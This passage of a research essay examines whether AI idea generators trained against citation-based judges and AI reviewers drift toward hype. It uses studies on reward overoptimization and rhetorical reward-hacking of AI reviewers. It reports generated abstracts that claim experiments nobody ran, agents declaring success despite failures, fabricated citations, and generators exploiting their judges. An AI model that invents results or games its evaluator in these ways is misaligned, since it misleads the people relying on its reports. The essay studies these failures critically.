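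Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That accuracy may not carry over to the generator's abstracts, which describe work that nobody has done. Published papers usually report completed work, and their citations partly reflect whether it held up.

The paper also reports results for a generator trained with a 4-billion-parameter language model as the judge, one that had never learned from citations. This generator's ideas won 73.0% of the votes, compared with about 50% expected from a generator that had learned nothing. So 23 of the 31.5 points gained with the citation-trained judge came from optimizing against the preferences of a model with no citation training, and training the judge on 720,000 pairs of papers added the other 8.5. On the later papers, the citation training added 12.5 points. Perhaps even a small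 model can recognise a good idea, or perhaps language models prefer similar abstracts and the generator learned to satisfy that preference. Because the voters were also language models, we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan designed the system in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) partly in response to this work. They worried that a judge trained on whole abstracts would pick up surface cues, such as how authors phrase their results or how popular the topic is. So they had a language model reduce each of about 100,000 computer science papers to a research goal and a description of the idea, leaving out the results. Their reward model predicts which of five citation classes an idea belongs to, from almost no citations a year to 40 or more. The generator receives a reward of 0 for an idea in the lowest predicted class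 and 5 for one in the highest.

The reward model predicted the right class 48.0% of the time. Always choosing the most common class would score about 21%, and GPT-5 scored 27.7%. But much of what the reward model learned may be about the topic. A simple statistical model that used only the words in the research goal scored 34.5%, and adding the description of the idea raised this to 36.2%. The generator receives the goal as its instructions and can't change it, so it can learn only from the part of the prediction that depends on the idea. Each paper also supplies its own goal and a single idea, so the reward model never learned from two real ideas for the same goal. Kale and colleagues don't report how well it would rank such ideas.

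| | Tong and colleagues | Kale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the judge | 720,341 pairs of papers | about 35,000 papers in five citation classes |
| Accuracy of the judge that trained the generator | 77.3% (of two papers) | 48.0% (of five classes) |
| Reward for an idea | win rate against seven others | predicted class, scaled from 0 to 5 |
| Weight of the penalty (β) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
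| Who rated the final ideas | GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 |
| Result | trained generator won 81.5% of votes | share rated impactful rose from 30.7% to 51.7% |
| Ideas tested by experiment | none | none |
| Count of promotional wording | none | none |

For the final rating in Kale's study, three OpenAI models compared each generated idea with the idea from the real paper with the same goal, and judged whether the generated one was of comparable impact. By majority vote, 30.7% of the untrained generator's ideas passed, compared with 51.7% of the trained generator's. Approval rates varied widely between the raters, with GPT-4.1 approving 82% of the trained generator's ideas and GPT-5.1, the newest of the three, approving 20%. All three rated the trained generator higher, which is solid evidence that models prefer its ideas, but it would be very generous to conclude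 that half of those ideas are impactful.

The trained generator's ideas seem to have won mainly by being more detailed. The untrained generator tended to describe a standard method in general terms, while the trained one proposed named modules, extra training stages and specific ways of combining them. Raters were told to look for specificity and reject vague ideas, so we would expect detailed ideas to win. Detail is useful to anyone carrying out the plan, but a language model can easily add components to a design, and only an experiment would show whether they help.

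### Results that nobody obtained

Tong and colleagues print three of their trained generator's ideas, each next to the untrained model's idea for the same paper. All six abstracts report successful experiments that never took place. For example, the trained generator proposed UG-VR, a method meant to help a language model explore a wider range of answers as it learns. According to the abstract, tests in mathematics, coding and scientific problem-solving show that it recovers correct answers that had been out of reach. The instructions probably encouraged these invented results, because they asked for an abstract like one for "a typical academic paper", and typical abstracts report results.

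Training didn't create the habit, since the untrained model does the same, but it didn't discourage it either. The judge learned from the abstracts of finished papers, where the reported results are usually real, and it can't check whether the results in a generated abstract are. The UG-VR abstract claims that the method narrows the spread of final answers while increasing the diversity of correct ones, which seems at odds with its purpose. All three raters still preferred it, and one of Gemini 3 Pro's reasons was that the idea was "better-branded".

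These examples are weak evidence about whether training inflated the wording. All six abstracts contain "novel", but in three of them it only describes something like the "novel tools" that a system might encounter. It promotes the work itself in one abstract from the untrained generator and two from the trained one, a difference of only one abstract among examples selected for the paper. Running the 139-word lexicon over all the test ideas from both generators would take very little effort and would be the most direct test of whether optimizing for citations produces the hype that human authors produce.

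Kale and colleagues tried to prevent hype by instructing the generator not to use words such as "novel", "superior" and "state-of-the-art", or to mention expected results. One of the five printed ideas from the trained generator nevertheless contains the phrase "a novel architecture" and a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets. A single lapse could happen with any model, but the reward model scored only the text, and nothing in the training penalised breaking the instructions.

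Systems that do run experiments also overclaim. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, published in January 2026, describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed, and the agents' recurring faults included declaring success despite obvious failures. Four attempts are too few to show how often this happens. No one trained these agents against a model of scientific reviewers, so the habit must have another source. It may come from the general tuning that makes chat models agreeable, or from the scientific papers in their training data, which rarely report failure.

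### How framing moves AI reviewers

If journals and conferences hand more of their reviewing to AI models, both human authors and AI systems that generate papers will have reason to learn what those models reward. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing how papers were presented while trying to keep the science the same. Two language models rewrote each of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly over six bands of human ratings, along six dimensions of rhetoric. Each dimension had a favourable version, such as more assertive claims of novelty, and an unfavourable one, such as more cautious claims. Five AI models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites on ICLR's rating scale, where 6 means roughly "acceptable".

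The table shows how much the average rating changed from the original paper's, across both rewriting models, all five reviewers and two sets of reviewing instructions.

| What the rewrite changed | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence, such as comparisons with other methods | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness of claims, especially about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
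| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The framing of evidence and of novelty mattered most. The chance of a rating of 6 or more was 13 percentage points higher when evidence was framed favourably rather than unfavourably, and 12 points higher when novelty was. Complex vocabulary made almost no difference. For novelty and breadth, the reviewers penalized modest framing more than they rewarded bold framing.

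These effects are real but small compared with other influences on an AI reviewer's score. Under the standard instructions, the rewritten papers averaged 7.7 from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 5.0 from Claude Sonnet 5. That gap is more than nine times the gain from the most effective favourable framing.

Li and colleagues also tried stricter instructions, which required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the model reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average scores fell by 1.36 points, but the reviewers became no less sensitive to framing. The gap between the two versions' evidence scores was larger, at 0.72 compared with 0.46 under the standard instructions.

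When the team combined all six favourable changes, the gain in ratings depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. Under the standard instructions, the more effective model raised ratings by an average of 0.29 in the first round and a total of 0.41 after the second, but a third round added little. The other model had raised them by only 0.08 after three rounds.

After the combined rewrite, papers that a reviewer had first rated between 1 and 3 gained an average of 1.42 points, while those rated between 8 and 10 lost 0.88. Most of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, since a very high score from a single review, like a very high grant score, is usually partly due to luck. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that good papers have nothing to gain from better rhetoric. Two other results support this explanation. Papers with low first scores also rose when the rewrite made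 their claims of novelty more cautious. And when Li and colleagues grouped papers by their human ratings, which aren't affected by chance variation in the AI reviewer's first scores, the average change was similar at every level, between +0.10 and +0.28.

The claim that the science stayed fixed may be too strong. The rewriting models were told to preserve methods, numbers and findings, and software checked that citations, equations and code survived. But the models could reorganise the text, alter tables and reinterpret results, and they were not required to keep the meaning of each sentence. An unfavourable rewrite that plays down a comparison with a rival method gives the reviewer less information about how good the paper's own method is. Some of the effect of evidence framing may therefore be a reasonable response to what the paper says, just as a human reviewer rightly marks down a paper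 that buries its main result.

Li and colleagues conclude that rhetoric "does not provide a universal reward hack", since its influence is selective, depends on the models involved and sometimes backfires. That seems right for single rewrites, although they also note that several earlier studies, including one by Yang and colleagues from June 2026, had raised AI reviewers' scores by changing presentation alone. A generator in training has an advantage over Li's rewriting models. Those models made one to three attempts at each paper without seeing how the final reviewers scored it, whereas Tong's generator received thousands of verdicts from the judge it was trained to satisfy. Li's models also had to work with the results in the paper, but a generator that writes abstracts for imaginary studies can invent evidence of any strength, and evidence affected the AI reviewers most.

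### When researchers can look up the answer

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, could check whether hypotheses were true because they limited them to claims about completed experiments in two published tables. One table, NAS-Bench-201, records how well each design in a large family of small neural networks classifies images. A hypothesis might be, for example, that changing one component of a network helps more when another component is of a certain type. The table has the results needed to test every such claim. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 (about 11%) are true under the study's rules.

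Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each proposed ten hypotheses at a time. Yang and Shi then had another model improve the generator's harness, meaning the instructions and steps around it, without changing the generator itself. In one version, the improving model kept the changes that raised an AI judge's rating of the hypotheses for novelty and quality. Yang and Shi tuned this harness with Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, then used it unchanged with the other two generators and on the second table, HPOBench, which covers the settings of simple neural networks.

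| Table and generator | True, simple request | True, tuned for the judge | Judge's score (2–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet | 79% | 43% | not comparable |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus | 87% | 28% | 8.3 to 8.9 |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT | 69% | 26% | 8.0 to 8.6 |
| HPOBench, Sonnet | 82% | 43% | 8.1 to 9.2 |
| HPOBench, Opus | 90% | 42% | 8.2 to 10.0 |
| HPOBench, GPT | 89% | 35% | 8.3 to 8.6 |

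Yang and Shi registered a prediction that the share of true hypotheses would fall, and it did in all six cases. The judge was asked whether experts would find the hypotheses surprising, so the tuned instructions forbade two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious". The share fell because those kinds were the most likely to be true. On HPOBench, the claims the system still made were also true less often than claims of the same kind from a simple request.

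The judge mainly rewarded a change in substance rather than wording. The system had learned to propose surprising hypotheses, which are usually false. When Yang and Shi removed the one-sentence explanation that came with each hypothesis, the judge still preferred the tuned sets in four of the six cases. GPT, acting as a second judge, also rated the tuned hypotheses as more novel in every case, but lower in quality, so its total score hardly rose.

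Yang and Shi describe this as a case study because the harness came from a single tuning run. Their example is also narrow, since few scientific hypotheses resemble claims about the entries in a table. But it is the only study here that measured whether the ideas were true, and the effect is too large to be noise.

The same paper contains the best evidence on the other side. In another version, the improving model optimized for true hypotheses that other AI models had doubted. It came up with a simple routine in which Sonnet drafts 30 hypotheses and then, in a separate step, keeps the 10 that it believes but expects other models to doubt. A panel of other Claude models doesn't select hypotheses and only supplies a baseline, by estimating in advance how likely each possible claim is to be true.

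Yang and Shi scored each run by its excess truth,

R = Σ (T − π),

where T is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's estimate, adjusted to match how often such claims turn out to be true. A true hypothesis that the panel thought 30% likely earns 0.7, and a false one that it thought 80% likely costs 0.8. The selection step raised R by 1.77 per run of ten compared with a simple request. It also beat a fresh batch of simple requests and a variant that kept the 10 drafts most likely to be true. The team had registered all three tests in advance.

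The share of true hypotheses rose only from 79% to 83%, about ten more true claims out of 240, which could be chance. The result is therefore better described as finding true claims that were less expected, without losing accuracy, than as making the system more accurate. The 240 selected hypotheses contain only 93 different claims, and the advantage over two of the three comparisons disappears without the ten claims that contributed most. The largest contribution came from avoiding a false claim that Sonnet often makes and that missed the study's threshold for truth by 0.07 percentage points. Yang and Shi tested the full routine with one generator on one table. When they applied its selection rule to GPT's hypotheses, it helped on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench.

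So selection can favour unexpected ideas without favouring false ones, at least when the system that designs the selection has information about which ideas were true. Tong's and Kale's systems had no such information. For most of science, the closest thing to it is citations, which arrive years later and favour popular topics and famous names as well as sound work.

Even a score based on truth can be flawed. Yang and Shi first measured surprise by asking the panel only how likely each effect was to be higher under the stated condition, and they counted the remaining probability as a forecast that it would be lower. Because the panel expected no effect in most cases, nearly every "lower" claim looked unsurprising, and no true one could earn credit. When Claude models received experimental data before they proposed hypotheses, they made more "higher" claims, and their scores went up. Three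 rounds of pre-registered tests confirmed the improvement, but an outside audit then traced it to the scoring, and it disappeared when the score was corrected.

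## How well does the human case predict what AI systems will do?

The human record is good evidence that AI systems will drift towards whatever their evaluators reward besides merit, but a poor guide to how fast or in what form. A generator in training gets far more feedback than any scientist, and its judge usually isn't updated to correct the errors the generator exploits. However, developers can limit how far training moves a generator, which nobody can do to a scientific field.

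### The argument and its premises

The case for treating scientists as a precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluators respond to framing as well as to merit.
2. Framing is cheaper to change than merit.
3. Producers get feedback on their scores, or evaluators select among them.
4. So output drifts towards stronger framing, whether or not merit improves.

Nothing in this list is specific to people, which is why the argument might carry over to machines.

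For people, the best evidence that evaluators respond to framing is the randomised trial in which spin made clinicians rate cancer treatments more highly. The evidence on promotional words shows only an association with funding. The evidence on AI reviewers is experimental, but the size of the effect depends on the reviewer. When Li and colleagues made papers' framing less favourable, Claude Sonnet 5's ratings fell by about 0.3 points on average across the six kinds of rewrite, while GPT-5.5's didn't fall. How much an AI judge rewards favourable framing therefore depends partly on which judge the developer chooses.

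A judge that checks only the surface of a text is easier to satisfy. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a preference model trained only on surface features of citations, not on whether the sources exist. It preferred the output of post-trained models, which developers had tuned further after initial training, 86% of the time, and it gave higher scores to text with more citations. Asking for citations also made post-trained models fabricate many more of them, but generally did not have this effect on the untuned versions. The study never varied the reward during training, so it can't show that the reward caused the fabrication.

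Framing takes scientists little effort and machines almost none. Li and colleagues spent $29,166 on 4,080 rewritten papers and about 42,000 reviews, or roughly $7 to rewrite and review each paper. A system that only generates ideas can't run experiments, so it can't improve its evidence. But it can write down a better idea as easily as a more impressive-sounding one. In Yang and Shi's experiment, drafting 30 hypotheses and keeping ten was enough to find true claims that were less expected. The effort saved by improving the framing instead of the substance is therefore probably smaller for ideas than for finished papers.

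People and machines differ most in how much feedback they get. A scientist who submits five papers and applications a year for 35 years, with three reviews of each, will read 525 reviews. The generator that Tong and colleagues trained received 112,000 verdicts from its judge in one training run. A review contains much more information than a verdict on which of two ideas is better, but it usually arrives months after submission.

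Those verdicts also agree somewhat with reviewers' opinions. The judge used to train the generator was itself trained only on citations, but it picked the higher-rated of two ICLR submissions 79.4% of the time, up from 65.3% before that training. The pairs were easy to tell apart because they came from the top and bottom tenths of submissions by review rating.

The three premises therefore hold for both people and AI systems, though not equally well. Whether the drift is harmful depends on how much the work itself improves along with it.

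### How much of a higher score is merit?

A simple model separates the two:

score = merit + b × framing.

Suppose merit and framing are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator writes 16 candidates. The evaluator gives framing a weight of b and picks the candidate with the highest score.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77. The standard deviation of the score is √(1 + b²), so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × √(1 + b²). On average, 1/(1 + b²) of that score comes from merit and the rest from framing.

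| Weight on framing (b) | Winner's score | Points from merit | Points from framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

With b = 1, real improvement and inflation are equal, so the winner is both better and more hyped than a typical candidate. With b = 0.5, the winner keeps almost 90% of the merit that an evaluator blind to framing would have found.

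Searching through more candidates doesn't change these shares. With b = 1, the top score among 1,000 candidates is 4.58, and half of it is still merit.

The Danish grant data allow a rough estimate of b for promotional adjectives. Funded proposals used more of them than rejected ones, by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the panels funded the top 17% of proposals by score, that gap implies a b of about 0.06, counting everything else that affects the score as merit. Adjusting for applicants' records might raise it to 0.08. At either value, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 proposals loses less than 1% of the available merit.

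Panels probably lose very little by slightly overvaluing adjectives. Other kinds of framing, such as an invented result, could have a much larger b because they can change an evaluator's whole view of a paper.

### When framing has no natural limit

The bell curve assumes that extreme framing is as rare as extreme merit, which favours the evaluator. Suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 contains an invented result impressive enough to add 20 points to its score, with everything else unchanged and b = 1.

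| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average merit | Merit without invented results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 22.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

As the number of candidates grows, the score keeps rising, but merit rises and then falls. An invented result hardly ever appears among 16 candidates but appears nearly two-thirds of the time among 1,000, and whenever it does, it wins regardless of the idea's merit.

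In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results about rewards that equal true quality plus an error. If the error has heavy tails, meaning that huge values are not especially rare, a generator can earn an arbitrarily high average reward by producing huge errors slightly more often, while staying very close to its starting point and getting no better. If error and quality are independent and both have light tails, as the bell curve does, then loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting point raises true quality without limit.

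Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, and the rewards looked light-tailed. Even text that a search program optimised for a high reward scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary output. This is reassuring about those two models, which score chat answers, but less so about a judge of scientific abstracts, where a generator can claim a result of any size. The researchers also note that error and quality don't seem to be independent in practice.

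According to the same paper, a bounded reward rules out the worst case. Tong and colleagues used a win rate as the reward, which can't exceed 1, so an idea with an invented breakthrough earns no more than one that narrowly beats each of its seven rivals. But the invented breakthrough still earns the maximum, so training makes such ideas more common.

### True quality under optimisation

Experiments have also produced this rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised GPT-3-era text generators against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and later fell.

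When they optimised by picking the best of n samples, the true score closely followed

R = d × (α − β × d).

Here d is the square root of the generator's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its initial value at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the smaller α to independent noise in the reward, which absorbs some of the optimisation just as framing does in the bell-curve model. This noise can never make true quality fall, so they attribute the decline, which the other constant measures, mainly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length.

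They also tested whether a penalty on divergence helps. It made the generator stop earlier but did not improve quality at a given divergence. Their formula implies that fresh human feedback would help more, because each new reward model learns from the generator's latest output, though this would reduce only the decline and not the noise.

More recent work gives a clearer answer on how much preference data a developer needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

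√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the limit on divergence. They checked the part about M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although using log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest models.

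Under this rule, the best achievable gain grows very slowly with more data. Doubling the 720,341 pairs that Tong and colleagues collected would raise it by about 2.5%. The rule also suggests a safe limit on divergence of about log(pM), where M is the number of pairs and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p were 1%, the limit for Tong's data would be about 9, roughly the divergence produced by picking the best of 20,000 samples.

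That figure is too optimistic for science. Aouad and colleagues found the peak in each test using the model they treated as the truth, and a developer training on citations has no such model. Both studies also define quality as whatever the rater prefers, and Gao's team acknowledges that its experiments leave out any gap between raters' judgments and what people really want. If citations partly reward framing, more citation data will only make a reward model copy that preference more exactly.

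### When inflation costs information

If every author adds the same amount of framing, everybody wastes some effort and newcomers have to learn the convention, but the ranking of the proposals doesn't change. A reader who knows the usual amount can subtract it.

Evaluators lose information when authors inflate by different amounts. Suppose a score is the sum of merit and framing, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and s. The correlation between score and merit is then 1/√(1 + s²). It is 0.89 when framing varies half as much as merit, 0.71 when they vary equally, and 0.45 when framing varies twice as much. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) explains that the evaluator cannot tell a strong candidate who exaggerates little from a weaker one who exaggerates more.

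By this measure, variation in promotional language between applicants matters more than its average level. The doubling in NIH abstracts could have left rankings unchanged if all applicants had increased their use equally. Differences between applicants, such as the gap between younger and older ones in the Danish data, could mislead a panel.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models how higher stakes make a score less informative. People in the model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. As the reward for a high score grows, people with more gaming ability pull further ahead, and the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. If the model fits grants, the recent fall in NIH's success rate should have made applications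 less informative about merit.

The same paper shows that adding an observer can make information worse for existing observers. Abstracts now have a new kind of observer, because developers train preference models on them. If authors start writing abstracts for AI judges, human readers could learn less from those abstracts.

The economists' follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), compares evaluators who respond to gaming in different ways. Each evaluator multiplies the observed score by a weight, β, to estimate merit. Authors then inflate in proportion to β times their gaming ability. If merit and gaming ability are independent and vary equally, the formulas in Frankel and Kartik's slides give these results:

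| Evaluator | Weight on the score (β) | Correlation of score with merit | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trusts the relationship from before anyone gamed it | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Keeps re-estimating until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Commits to a lower weight and sticks to it | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

An evaluator that never updates, such as a frozen preference model, does as badly as one that ignores the applications altogether. Experienced reviewers are more like an evaluator that keeps updating, because they learn to expect some exaggeration and allow for it.

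The best evaluator in the table gives the score less weight than the evidence seems to justify. This discourages inflation and so makes the score more accurate, but the evaluator will always be tempted to give the more accurate score more weight. Frankel and Kartik mention other work that argues for making some decisions at random, which has a similar effect. A funder, for example, might draw lots among good proposals, so that a slightly more exciting one has less of an advantage.

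Gaming a measure doesn't always make it less informative. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compares similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, probably because richer students prepared more, yet the entrance exam scores predicted college outcomes better. The ability to prepare for a test may also help in college.

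Something similar could be true of science, where a person who can sell a project may also be good at recruiting colleagues and explaining the findings. The argument is much weaker for an AI that generates ideas, because its skill at persuading a judge doesn't help whoever later tries to make an idea work.

### Effort spread over several tasks

Framing can take effort away from merit as well as add noise to the score. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that incentive pay affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention among tasks. Its main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers may respond by drilling the basic skills that the tests measure and neglecting curiosity and creative thinking.

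Suppose an applicant has ten hours left before a deadline. An hour of preliminary experiments adds 0.1 points of merit, and an hour of editing adds 0.3 points of framing. If the panel weights the two equally, the applicant should spend all ten hours editing. Halving the weight on framing doesn't change that, since an hour of editing is still worth 0.15 points. If the weight on framing falls below one third of the weight on merit, the applicant should spend all ten hours on experiments. Real applicants get less from each extra hour of editing, so they would shift more gradually, but a small reduction in the reward for framing may still have very little effect.

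Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest several remedies that have parallels in science. One is a fixed wage, which can be better than incentive pay when the important task is hard to measure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long-term support for individual scientists resembles this. Another is to remove the reward for the competing task, as Registered Reports remove the reward for positive results. Kale and colleagues tried something similar with a reward model, cutting abstracts down to a goal and an idea before training it.

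Scientists have to divide their working hours between improving merit and improving framing, but a generator could improve both together. If training limits how far the generator can move from its starting point, however, changes that improve merit compete with changes that improve framing. Kwa and colleagues expect that when this limit is fixed and the reward has a heavy-tailed error, training will give up quality to make the exploits more extreme. So a limit meant to prevent drift could also cause more of the permitted change to go into framing.

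### Where people and machines differ

Several differences suggest that AI systems will drift further than scientists have. Human reviewers learn to discount familiar tricks, and the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found in how polished AI-assisted papers fare may be an example. A developer can imitate this by retraining the judge model on the generator's latest work. This takes days for chat answers, which people can rate immediately, but years for research ideas judged by citations, and most generated ideas will never be published or cited.

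Scientists also have reputations to protect. An applicant who promises a breakthrough and delivers nothing may face the same reviewers at renewal, whereas a generator's reward usually depends only on the text. Many scientists chose a fairly insecure career out of curiosity and would be embarrassed to exaggerate, which limits how much rewards influence them. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a low willingness to cheat counts as low gaming ability. Developers train chat models to be honest too, but the generators in the studies by Tong's and Kale's teams still wrote about results that nobody had obtained.

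The training penalty works in the other direction. Developers can also stop training at any point, compare versions and go back to an earlier one, whereas scientists can't roll back a style that has spread through their field. But developers need a measure of merit to know when to stop, and the studies that train generators on citations haven't had one.

Preference models also learn from literature that is already inflated. If nearly every abstract contained "novel", the word would not help a judge tell well-cited papers from poorly cited ones, so the judge would learn to give it little weight. The judge can still learn the remaining link between hype and citations, such as the one Stavrova and colleagues found in leading journals. The generator picks up the average level of hype from the recent papers in its training data, so its style is promotional before any judge has scored it.

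The last difference is that human applicants vary in how much they oversell their proposals, so their scores mix merit with salesmanship. A single trained generator may inflate all its ideas by about the same amount, in which case a judge could still rank them against one another quite well. Comparisons would be less reliable when a funder weighs those ideas against proposals from people, or when several generators with different training compete.

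### What would show the precedent holding or failing

Some of these predictions are easy to test, because a developer can save a generator at each stage of training and examine every version. Tools other than the lexicon of 139 adjectives already exist for measuring framing. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) scores an abstract by comparing it with a calibrated panel of AI personas, to separate bold style from strong results. *RIGOURATE* (2026) extracts a paper's claims, finds the paper's evidence for them and scores how far the claims go beyond that evidence. Both use AI models as judges, so researchers would need to check their scores on generated text against the judgments of human readers.

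The human precedent would hold if:

- framing rose steadily from one saved version to the next, while experts who read neutral summaries of the ideas saw less improvement than the judge did
- much of the trained generator's advantage disappeared after another program rewrote both sets of ideas in the same plain style
- framing rose faster when developers used a judge that is more sensitive to it, such as Claude Sonnet 5 rather than GPT-5.5
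- retraining the judge on the generator's own output reduced the inflation for a while, before the generator found something else.

The human case would be a poor guide to AI systems if the judge's scores rose without an increase in promotional framing, or if the ideas succeeded more often when scientists tried them. A fair test of the ideas would pick some at random from the trained and untrained generators, hide their source and pay laboratories to carry them out. Machine-learning ideas are a sensible starting point because many experiments take days and cost little.

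The human case seems likely to predict only part of what AI systems will do. Training could leave promotional wording unchanged and still widen the gap between score and merit in ways that scientists seldom use. Yang and Shi's system did something like this when it learned to propose surprising but mostly false hypotheses, and Kale's generator mostly learned to add detail. A researcher who counted only promotional words would have missed both changes.

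The timing of any drift would also help identify its cause. If merit and framing both follow bell curves, they rise together from the start, so early gains in merit don't show that a system is safe to push further. If there are rare, very large exploits, merit looks fine until the search is long enough to find one. Gao's experiments produced a smooth decline, which would give a developer who can measure quality well time to notice. A sudden jump in the judge's score, with no matching change in what experts think of the ideas, would suggest that the generator had found an exploit of the kind Kwa and colleagues describe.
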